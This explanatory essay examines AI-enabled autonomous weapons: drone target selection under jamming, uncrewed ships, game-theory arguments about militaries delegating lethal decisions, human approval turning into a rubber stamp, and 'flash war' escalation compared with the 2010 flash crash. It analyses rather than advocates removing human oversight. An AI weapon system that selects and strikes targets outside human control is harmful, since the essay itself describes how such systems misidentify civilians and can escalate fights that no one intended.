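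Even a small error rate can matter during a long search. If a drone examines ten pictures a second for five minutes, and its program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting a false target in each picture, the chance of at least one false target across all 3,000 pictures is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors tend to repeat, because a water tank that looks like a propane tank in one picture will probably look like one in the next. Checking several pictures before attacking would therefore filter out brief errors but not repeated ones.

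Recognising the object correctly may not be enough either. A program that can find a propane tank won't take account of a family standing beside it unless engineers have also trained it to detect people and programmed what it should do when it finds them. A program may also correctly identify a truck or a soldier but fail to detect that the truck belongs to a hospital or that the soldier is trying to surrender.

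Once the software has selected an object, it steers the drone to keep that object in the right part of the camera's view until impact. If something blocks the way, as the building did in Zaporizhzhia, the drone can hit the obstacle even though it selected the right target.

Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises an earlier New York Times report, describes current systems as brittle and often less precise than a skilled pilot. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, is more confident, saying in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that an autonomous system can see a target sooner than a person and be more agile. These views are compatible, because a system can react faster than any pilot and still cope badly with a situation its designers didn't expect.

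### Why nobody was flying them

Both attacks were slow enough for a person to oversee. The quadcopters in the Ukrainian test covered their 3 to 5 kilometres at 18 to 30 kilometres per hour, about the speed of a bicycle. A Molniya is faster, but even at 120 kilometres per hour it would need 30 seconds for its last kilometre. A pilot with a working video link could have looked at the target in that time. The petrol station was a fixed target, so the people who chose it could have taken weeks to decide.

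Jamming is a much better explanation for why drones attack without pilots. A piloted drone has to receive commands and send back video, and an enemy can jam either signal. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, because they no longer need a stable link. At those rates, a unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two.

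Much of that gain is available if a person chooses the target before the link fails. Target selection by software is more useful when the target moves or is too far behind the front for a pilot to see. Ukraine's defence ministry gives a similar reason for adding AI to its longer-range drones. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), officials say the goal is to reach such targets despite dense jamming and air defences. They also mention a faster tempo as a benefit, but they mean the pace of a whole campaign rather than the last seconds of an attack.

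A drone without a radio link is also harder to find. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that the new Molniya gives off no radio signals for Ukrainian electronic-warfare systems to lock on to. Ukrainian crews have still shot some down over Zaporizhzhia with interceptor drones.

At short range, a cable can let a person keep flying a drone despite jamming. In 2025 Russian troops used Molniya drones that unrolled a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carried clear video that no jammer could block. ISW cites Russian bloggers who claimed ranges of 20 and 40 kilometres. According to Beskrestnov, the cable leaves less room for explosives and shortens the drone's range. A cable also can't help a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres. Jamming therefore makes autonomy more attractive as distance grows, but not always necessary.

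Ukraine faces the same problem when it attacks targets deep inside Russia. Beskrestnov expects jamming to eventually cover all of Russia and make satellite navigation impossible there. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets by itself in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

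### Fast drones over Kyiv

Newer drones leave people less time to act. The jet-powered Geran-5 can reach 1,000 kilometres per hour, according to NV's *Russian Geran-5 drones reach 1,000 km/h as Chinese engineers aid development* (2026). At that speed it covers the last kilometre in 3.6 seconds, too little time for a pilot to study a street and choose a building. But a planner can choose a building before launch, so the speed mainly reduces the time defenders have to shoot the drone down.

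On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones in a daytime attack that killed ten people in Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Kryzhanivska writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that the drones used autonomous guidance and are more effective at night, and that analysts think Russia is flying them by day to train and calibrate its guidance systems for later attacks. On 3 December one drone hit a shopping centre, killing at least four people, and another killed a person in a block of flats.

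*Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Russia is increasingly using AI target detection over Kyiv to get around jamming. Beskrestnov said that when jamming works, a drone running the standard program keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while one running another program strikes wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports Beskrestnov's warning that jamming can't bring these drones down or redirect them. In a city, jamming may therefore save the intended target but put its neighbours at greater risk.

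These reports don't establish that software selected any of the people or buildings hit in December. "Autonomous guidance" can mean only that a drone finds its own way to a place a person has chosen. A drone that dives at random after losing its way hasn't selected a target. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the software, or at least a reliable account of how the operators had set it. In every case, though, people decided before launch what the drone would do if it lost its way, and some chose programs that end in an explosion over a city.

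### Uncrewed ships

Ukraine has used uncrewed boats in combat more than any other country. It has sunk several Russian warships with them, and by August 2026 they were helping to enforce a blockade, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). People generally steer these boats by video over a satellite link. When Ukraine's security service showed a new version of its Sea Baby boat in October 2025, it said AI helped tell friend from foe, but operators still controlled the boat from screens in a van. Ukrainian military intelligence also said missiles from its Magura boats had shot down two Russian fighter jets in May 2025. Such missiles steer themselves after launch, as they do when a pilot fires them from an aircraft.

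Boats have some advantages over small drones in staying in contact. They can carry larger antennas, and no hills or buildings block the signal on the open sea. They are also slow enough to supervise. A boat travelling at 80 kilometres per hour takes seven and a half minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and an operator can use much of that time to identify the ship ahead.

The US Navy has focused on ships that can sail by themselves. In August 2025 DARPA christened *Defiant*, a 55-metre ship designed never to have anyone on board. Much of the challenge is keeping an engine running for months without a mechanic and avoiding other vessels. Reuters reported that in a test off California in 2025, one US drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Weapons have stayed under closer human control. When a US drone boat fired small missiles at a target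 boat in a 2023 exercise near the Arabian Peninsula, an operator ashore made the decision to fire.

In a 2010 test, an underwater drone detected a mock submarine and fired an unarmed torpedo at it with no human help, according to a paper by Chinese researchers that the South China Morning Post described in 2021. The researchers had supplied the mock submarine, and it was the only target. China showed very large underwater drones, some nearly 20 metres long, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but people can't tell from a parade what the drones' software does.

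The case for letting a machine decide is stronger under water than on the surface, because seawater absorbs most radio waves. Sound travels much farther, but at only about 1.5 kilometres per second. A drone 15 kilometres from its operator would wait at least 20 seconds for an answer. Sound also carries too little data for good video, and an enemy could hear the signals.

From 1979, long before modern AI, the US Navy had a mine called CAPTOR that listened for submarines and, when it detected one, released a torpedo by itself. The Navy never used CAPTOR in battle, and there is no confirmed public case of an uncrewed ship or underwater drone attacking an enemy without a human decision.

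## Does fear of a faster enemy force militaries to delegate?

Jamming explains most of the attacks that drones in Ukraine have made while out of human contact. According to the rivalry argument, militaries will delegate decisions to machines even when the link to a person works, because they fear an enemy that has already done so and can fire first.

### The case for delegating

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for automated defenses on a podcast in March 2026, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic about the use of its models in weapons. In his main scenario, described in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. Michael argued that a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, while an automatic response would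 carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could oppose a laser that shot down drones by itself to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Both examples are defences against incoming weapons, where the case for removing the person from the decision is strongest. Even there, 90 seconds may be enough for a person to decide, unless the interceptor needs most of that time to reach the missile.

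Anthropic objected that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but its chief executive accepted in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". On weapons, at least, the company and the department disagreed more about timing than principle.

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had made speed official policy that January. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He was writing mostly about how quickly the military adopts AI. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and did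 not order anyone to let machines fire without approval. But one of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The idea was familiar in the Pentagon by 2015, when Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, spoke of operating at "machine speed" (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

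The argument applies even to a government that dislikes autonomous weapons. A navy might trust its officers' judgement more than any software and want every navy to keep officers in charge. But if enemy ships fire without waiting for human approval, the navy's sailors could die while an officer is still deciding, and changing the rule after the battle wouldn't save them. The navy can't inspect the enemy's software, so if it keeps requiring human approval, it risks its sailors' lives by relying on the enemy to do the same.

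Natasha Bajema, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, finds this logic worrying but powerful. In a 2024 interview with Defense News, Bajema called it the "terminator problem," meaning that if one state has such weapons, all the others believe they need them. Bajema also doubted that anyone would insist on holding the machines back during a battle between China and the United States.

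### The delegation game

Game theory can show how much of this follows from rivalry alone. Suppose two navies, A and B, each decide before a war whether to keep human approval or to delegate. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps approval, A does better by delegating (4 instead of 3). If B delegates, A still does better by delegating (1 instead of 0). Delegating is therefore A's dominant choice, because it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had both kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

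The result depends heavily on the 4, which is right only if a navy gains more from being the only one to delegate than it loses through its machines' mistakes. If those machines sometimes sink a neutral ferry or start an unwanted fight, the right number might be 2. Each navy would then do best by copying the other, and two navies that trusted each other could both keep requiring human approval.

How much trust they need depends on what each could lose. A navy should keep approval as long as it thinks the chance that the enemy has delegated is below

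g ÷ (g + l)

Here g is what the navy gains by keeping human approval if the enemy does too, and l is what it loses by keeping approval if the enemy has delegated. With a payoff of 2 for delegating alone, g is 3 − 2 = 1 and l is 1 − 0 = 1, so the limit is 50%. If being the slower side meant losing the whole fleet, and that lowered its payoff from 0 to −8, l would be 9 and the limit would fall to 10%. Fear can therefore lead a navy to delegate even when it thinks the enemy probably hasn't.

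The table varies only the two payoffs for acting alone. Both navies still get 3 if they keep approval and 1 if they delegate.

| Assumption | Payoff for delegating alone | Payoff for keeping approval alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wins and the machines are reliable | 4 | 0 | Delegate, whatever the enemy does |
| Speed wins, but the machines make costly mistakes | 2 | 0 | Delegate if the enemy is more than 50% likely to |
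| The same, and the slower side loses its fleet | 2 | −8 | Delegate if the enemy is more than 10% likely to |
| The machines make costly mistakes and speed rarely decides the battle | 2 | 2 | Keep approval, whatever the enemy does |

Rivalry is equally strong in all four rows. The rows differ in whether faster decisions win battles and whether the machines work, which are both empirical questions.

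Better information about the enemy would help in the two middle rows, but it would be hard to get. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Horowitz, in which US ships blockade Cuba in 1962 with weapons that fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. The Americans would have struggled to convince Moscow that the weapons really were automatic. A navy would have the same trouble proving that its officers still approved every shot, because the ships would look the same either way. In the first row, information alone wouldn't help, since each side would delegate even if it knew that the other had not. The two sides would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it, which is part of what states are discussing in treaty talks.

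The game also assumes that each navy chooses once, before the war. Real weapons, including Patriot and Phalanx, often let operators switch between human approval and automatic fire. A navy that can survive the first attack can keep human approval in peacetime and delegate only after the enemy does. Rivalry would then push it to build autonomous weapons but not necessarily to use them. Walrus, the Ukrainian developer, said both sides in the drone war could already let software choose targets but seldom did. However, a frightened commander might switch to automatic fire too early.

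Militaries have reason to delegate some decisions even if their rivals don't. A ship with seven seconds to respond to a missile is safer with an automatic gun whether or not the enemy has one, and the gun doesn't threaten ships that aren't attacking. The dilemma is sharpest for weapons that search for and attack an enemy's forces, because whatever one side builds to protect itself then endangers the other.

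### Soldiers who interrupted their robots

Advocates of delegation have some evidence from simulations that human approval slows a force down. In 2020 DARPA and the US Army were running the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme, which simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of autonomous drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated machines. An expert on the programme told an Army conference that the swarms were meant to become "fire and forget", but "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

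Breaking Defense, a US defence news site, reported three costs of such interruptions:

- **Lost time.** Sending a picture of the target to a person and waiting for a decision is "an eternity at machine speed", the expert said.
- **Dependence on the network.** A robot that needs permission can do nothing when it can't reach anyone. The person also needs at least one clear picture and often video, which is much harder to send through jamming than a short message.
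- **Tactics limited to human ideas.** AI that practises over thousands or millions of simulated fights mostly finds odd tactics that fail, but occasionally finds a very good one. It can't use them if people dictate every move.

The expert concluded that the United States would lose "if we slow the AI to human speed." Reporters could attend only if they did not name the speakers, and the remarks included no data on how often soldiers interrupted the swarms, how many seconds this delayed them, or whether the interrupted swarms lost more fights. The remarks are useful testimony about how soldiers behaved but weak evidence about who would win a war.

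The simulation probably also made interruptions look worse than they would be in combat. The machines could recognise targets and threats in its simplified world, which they cannot yet do in the real one. Soldiers who interrupted them therefore lost as much time as they would in combat but had fewer mistakes to catch.

The three problems don't all need the same solution either. Only a machine that can act without permission solves the network problem, but people can approve an unfamiliar tactic in advance. In simulated dogfights, for example, AI pilots learned to fly straight at an opponent and shoot just before a collision. An air force could study that move for months, decide whether to allow it, and still have a person choose which aircraft to attack.

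### Planning in under a minute

The US Air Force has published figures from a related series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which tested planning without firing weapons. In the second experiment, in August 2025, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to read them, so software would also have to choose which ones the officer saw.

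The third experiment took place in Las Vegas that September. Six companies and one Air Force team brought software, and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. A good answer had to set out a course of action and the aircraft, fuel, routes, timing and supporting forces it needed.

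In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The programs answered in under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Of the best program's options, 97% were viable. One officer said some outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not to use unchanged.

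The gap is impressive, but the test conditions favoured the programs. John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, explained why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems and deliberately put people under stress. Most of the staff knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both the staff and the programs received about 20 pages of background, which the staff often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had reworked all the documents beforehand so that its program could read them.

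The 97% is also the best program's score, while the 48% is for people in general. A fairer test would compare the best program with the best human team, or the average program with the average team. None of the programs was ready for real operations, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff reach an executable plan.

Even if the result is accurate, it is a weak argument for removing people. If a program produces good options in one minute, an officer can spend ten minutes checking them and still finish eight minutes sooner than before. Ohlund himself presented the time saving as compatible with people making the final decision. However, commanders might not give the officer those ten minutes, because an enemy with the same software might act sooner.

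### When the person is the problem

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, think that adding people to AI-run systems can make them perform worse. They reject the common view that a person working with AI will outperform either one alone. They argue that in intense fighting, sensors and autonomous weapons will produce decisions faster than people can handle them, and each late answer will make the next one more out of date.

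Hill and Gerras compare the officer to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. Lucy hides the ones she can't wrap in her clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Officers with too many decisions would also improvise, in ways that their superiors might not notice:

1. They might bundle many small decisions into one, and lose track of what they were approving.
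2. They might accept the machine's recommendations without proper checks.
3. They might change the system's settings without permission, for example so that fewer decisions needed a person.

One real-world example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another recalled hearing that 36,000 more targets were waiting, which would take one person 200 hours to review at 20 seconds each.

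The example supports the claim that people under pressure become rubber stamps, but it's much weaker evidence that militaries have no choice but to delegate. Nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that they had to keep up with a faster enemy machine. Commanders could have asked for fewer targets, assigned more officers or accepted a slower campaign. Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can slow the "decision clock". That is true during a missile attack, but an attacker can often take more time over its own list of targets.

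Americans for Responsible Innovation starts from the same problem in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) but concludes that the law should protect some time for people to think. Hill and Gerras also believe that a person who only presses "approve" is no safeguard, but they take this as a reason to prepare for machines that decide alone, which they consider probably inevitable. They still end their series by calling for arms control.

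### Would machines obey the laws of war better?

Some people would delegate even if no enemy did. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in a 2009 book that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or a desire for revenge. A robot does not seek revenge, and because it is expendable, it can hold its fire until its target is clearly identified. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any planned attack that broke the laws of war or the commander's orders.

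In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that a system that hit its intended target more reliably than an 18-year-old "on their fifth cigarette" would seem like a better weapon, provided that people remained responsible for using it. He also compared today's guided weapons with the area bombing of the Second World War, which killed far more civilians around each target.

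Lukas Filler, a critic of the argument, replies that it "mistakes consistency for morality". In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler writes that machines don't seek revenge, but they can't recognise mercy either. A program trained in cities might learn to treat certain behaviour as hostile, then wrongly flag farmers for whom that behaviour is normal. It would make the same mistake every time while working as its designers intended. But Filler also thinks a commander who chose a more predictable but less discriminating human process bears some responsibility for the deaths of civilians whom a more precise but less proven machine would have spared.

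Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection. A leader who wants to commit an atrocity needs many people to cooperate, and human soldiers can refuse. Amodei warns that autonomous weapons could remove this safeguard, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). An ethical governor would not restore that safeguard if the same leader controlled the software.

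Measurements could help settle whether machines or soldiers would harm fewer civilians, but they would have to cover the same confusing situations for both. The drone experiments and attacks in earlier sections don't provide that comparison. Arkin's governor also doesn't require delegation, because engineers could fit it to a weapon that a soldier aims. The weapon would then fire only if the soldier decided to attack and the software didn't block the shot.

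The humane argument also conflicts with the rivalry argument. Arkin's robot is safer for civilians because it can wait, even at the risk of being destroyed. A military that delegates in order to fire first can't claim that advantage in the same fight.

### Do faster decisions win wars?

Faster decisions can win a duel between two armed drones at close range, but they matter much less when other steps take longer. Suppose an air force spends 19 minutes planning a raid, an hour preparing the aircraft and 90 minutes flying to the target. Software that plans in one minute shortens the operation by about 11%, from 169 minutes to 151. If an officer then spends five minutes checking the plan, the operation is still 13 minutes shorter than it was without the software.

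Horowitz makes a similar point about trucks that carry nuclear missiles. AI might help find them, but an attacker would still have to pass on their positions, launch weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, and by then the trucks would have moved. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers 40 kilometres during a missile's one-hour flight, and about seven more if the attacker first takes ten minutes to decide. An instant decision would remove only those seven. Updating the missile's target in flight would help more, but the attacker would have to keep tracking a truck whose crew is trying to hide it.

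The supply of drones also limits how much a military can gain from faster decisions. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Software that picks targets faster doesn't replace lost drones, and it may use up the supply sooner.

Politics slows wars down too. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Yet the war that Russia expanded in February 2022 is in its fifth year, because neither government has been able to win or willing to accept the other's terms. A war with very fast attacks can therefore still last for years. Speed may still be useful, because both sides have drones and their advantages may cancel out, as they do in the game when both navies delegate.

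*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives a deeper reason to doubt that automation will produce quick victories. It treats AI as a cheaper way to make statistical predictions. In Georgia Tech's summary, the paper's model divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about what to do given one's goals, and action. When prediction gets cheaper, the other parts become more valuable, much as cheap printing makes good writing more valuable.

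A program might predict, for example, that a convoy is 90% likely to be carrying ammunition. It can't determine how much risk to nearby civilians the attack justifies, or whether destroying the convoy would ruin a ceasefire that the government wants. Officers, lawyers and ministers may disagree about that, and the enemy will try to corrupt the data behind the prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" instead of rapid robotic wars, and think people will become more important. They call AI's overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate".

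Their argument applies best to commanders and governments. A ship's last-ditch gun has good data about an incoming missile and a goal that nobody on board disputes, so very little judgement is needed once the crew has switched it on. Prediction and judgement are also harder to separate in practice than in their model. CSIS warns that the line between them will blur as officers come to depend on AI. A program's ranking of 20 targets already reflects some choices about what matters, even if an officer formally decides.

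Lindsay also doubts that the next war will be today's war with faster machines. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he writes that the politics and organisation of war might change along with AI. If so, a navy that delegated in order to win gun duels might find its enemy attacking its data or ports instead.

According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has pointed out that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner or make it lose sooner. A navy whose software has misjudged the enemy benefits from a slow war because it has time to notice the mistake.

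### Why militaries might keep control

Horowitz thinks the rivalry argument leaves out how militaries behave. They are often conservative about new technology, and they want reliable weapons because their own people die when weapons fail. A drone that attacks the wrong thing wastes ammunition and may hit its own side. Commanders also like to control their forces, especially the most destructive ones. In 2016, General Robin Rand, the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command, said of the B-21 bomber then in development, "I like the man in the loop", particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons.

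Nuclear forces are the hardest test of the idea that fear leads to delegation, since a government may have only minutes to respond to an attack that could destroy it. Governments have mostly left the decision to people. They have built submarines and mobile launchers that can survive a first strike, so that a leader who waits can still retaliate. In the game, this improves the outcome for the slower side. Horowitz therefore expects the temptation to automate nuclear decisions dangerously to be strongest in countries that doubt their weapons would survive. Navies could also make waiting safer in conventional war by spreading out their ships, using decoys or buying more interceptors.

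The Soviet Union had such doubts and built a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Most say that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Fear did lead to delegation, but on those accounts people would still have decided whether to launch. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would be a clearer exception, as Horowitz acknowledges.

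These incentives work only if commanders know how reliable their weapons are. The Army wanted Patriot to work and still, in Hawley's view, became far too confident in its automatic mode. Horowitz expects such overconfidence when a technology is new, sometimes followed by excessive distrust. He worries less about a rogue swarm than about senior leaders trusting AI advice too much, because they may lack the training and procedures that constrain soldiers in the field.

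Testing is the main way to correct such mistakes, and Horowitz says the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly is a major reason the US military has adopted it slowly. Hegseth's strategy, however, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Some of these barriers may be pointless paperwork, but if the board also waives tests that would have revealed a dangerous fault, commanders could delegate to a weapon they would have refused had they known how it behaved.

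## What happens when fast machines fight each other?

Even years of testing can't show a navy how its weapons and an enemy's will react to each other, because it doesn't have the enemy's software. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns that this could lead to a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, he described this as fighting between machines that grows so fast that people struggle to control it. He thinks it might take several decades before machines fight like this along a whole front, but a clash between two small groups would need much less time.

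Altmann and Sauer (2017) give a more detailed version in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control on military robots. They imagine two swarms close together during a severe political crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits might lose its weapons before it can use them. A false sign, such as sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, could set off a real counterattack, and the other swarm would then respond. Rivals don't train together, so nobody could have tested the exchange beforehand. Altmann and Sauer expect this only where both sides have such weapons.

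Their simplest example of such a loop is a biology textbook. In April 2011 two Amazon sellers let software set their prices for it, and within weeks the price reached $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program charged 0.998 times the other seller's price, while the other charged 1.27 times the first one's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, which takes a $50 book to about $24 million in 55 rounds. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

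Fighting between machines can grow in the same way. Let a be the average number of shots that side A's machines fire for each shot they receive, and b the same number for side B. The exchange grows if

a × b > 1

If both sides fire 1.5 shots for each one they receive, a single mistaken shot by one side leads that side to fire about 58 shots in its fifth round of replies. If both fire only 0.8 on average, because their software leaves some shots unanswered, the exchange dies out. Speed affects how quickly the rounds follow each other but not whether the fighting grows, so with restrained rules, faster forces would stop sooner.

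### A clash in 49 seconds

An invented encounter shows how rules that look defensive can combine badly. Navies A and B each have four uncrewed ships near a disputed island, and 12 kilometres separate the two groups. The ships fire automatically, while an officer on each side watches and can stop them. Both navies use the same rules:

- A ship that sees signs of a missile launch locks its targeting radar on the suspected attacker and launches a decoy to draw the missile away.
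- A ship that detects both a radar lock and a launch treats them as an attack and fires one missile back.
- A ship under attack warns the others in its group, which lock their radars on the nearest enemy ships and launch decoys too.

The missiles fly at 300 metres per second, so they take 40 seconds to arrive.

| Second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sunlight glints off ship B1. Software on ship A1 classifies the flash as a missile launch. |
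| 1 | A1 locks its radar on B1 and launches a decoy. |
| 3 | B1 detects the lock and the launch, and fires a missile at A1. |
| 5 | A1 detects a real attack and fires at B1. It warns the other A ships, which lock on to the other B ships and launch decoys. |
| 7 | The other three B ships fire. |
| 9 | The other three A ships fire. Eight missiles are now in the air. |
| 43 | The first missile reaches A1. |
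| 49 | The last missiles arrive. |

If each officer needs 20 seconds to decide, an order to cease fire comes after the last launch. The order can still help if missiles can be aborted in flight, as Patriot interceptors can. But an officer who aborts alone will lose ships while the enemy's survive. The two officers would have to reach each other by radio and agree to abort together, with about 20 seconds left. Each would also have evidence that the other side started it. A's records show a launch by B at second 0, and B's records show a radar lock and a launch by A at second 1.

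A1 had time to avoid this, because a real missile launched at second 0 would not have arrived until second 40. A1 could have spent 10 of those seconds checking with its radar, found nothing coming and done nothing. If the alarm had been real, it would still have had 30 seconds to respond. But a missile launched from 1 kilometre away would arrive in just over 3 seconds, too soon for such a check. The flash war argument therefore depends heavily on Altmann and Sauer's assumption that the swarms are close together.

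One cautious side can also break the loop. If navy B had required a person to approve each missile, its officer could have spent 20 seconds watching the decoy fall into the sea, and nobody would have fired a missile. In a real attack, however, B might have lost a ship by waiting those 20 seconds.

The fighting would probably spread more slowly than it began. A missile at the same speed needs 28 minutes to reach a base 500 kilometres away, long enough for leaders to learn of the first clash. But launches could spread much faster, since warnings travel by radio, and leaders couldn't call the missiles back if they had no way to abort.

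Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a slower way for such fighting to spread. In their fictional scenario, leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter "red lines" into their drone fleets. Each violation triggers an excessive counterattack that crosses another line. The leaders could loosen the rules, but that would make them look weak to their voters, and the war eventually kills almost everyone. The story shows that a flash war might need politicians who won't back down as well as machines that react quickly, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

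### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash", in which US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

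High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began passing them to one another, which the official report calls "hot potato" trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

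By 2:45:28 the E-mini had less than 1% of the buy orders it had at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

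Prices on the stock exchanges kept falling a little longer. The Dow Jones index reached its low at 2:47, 9.16% below the previous day's close, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that one share worth more than $40 had briefly sold for a cent. Its last remaining buy order was probably a placeholder that nobody expected to use. She thought a person would probably have prevented such trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price, in 286 securities.

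The crash is good evidence that programs can interact in ways that none of their designers intended, but speed was only part of the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the other short-term traders in the study together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000. A person had chosen to make that sale with a program that ignored the price, and a slower market might have had trouble with it too.

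The trading pause was also narrower than Altmann and Sauer suggest when they write that circuit breakers suspended high-speed trading. It lasted five seconds and covered one contract on one exchange. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, because the Dow had not fallen far enough.

### What markets have and wars lack

The pause worked because the E-mini trades on a single exchange, so every program had to stop at the same moment and no trader lost anything by stopping first. Two navies have no equivalent that could stop both sides at once. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack these fail-safes, and told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to "call timeout" in a war.

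Even in a market, a halt may not work if only one side stops. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares. Some people told Schapiro's agency that this had sent orders to exchanges that were still trading automatically, leaving fewer buyers overall. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers. The danger is clearer in a war, because a fleet that stops firing while the enemy continues may lose its ships.

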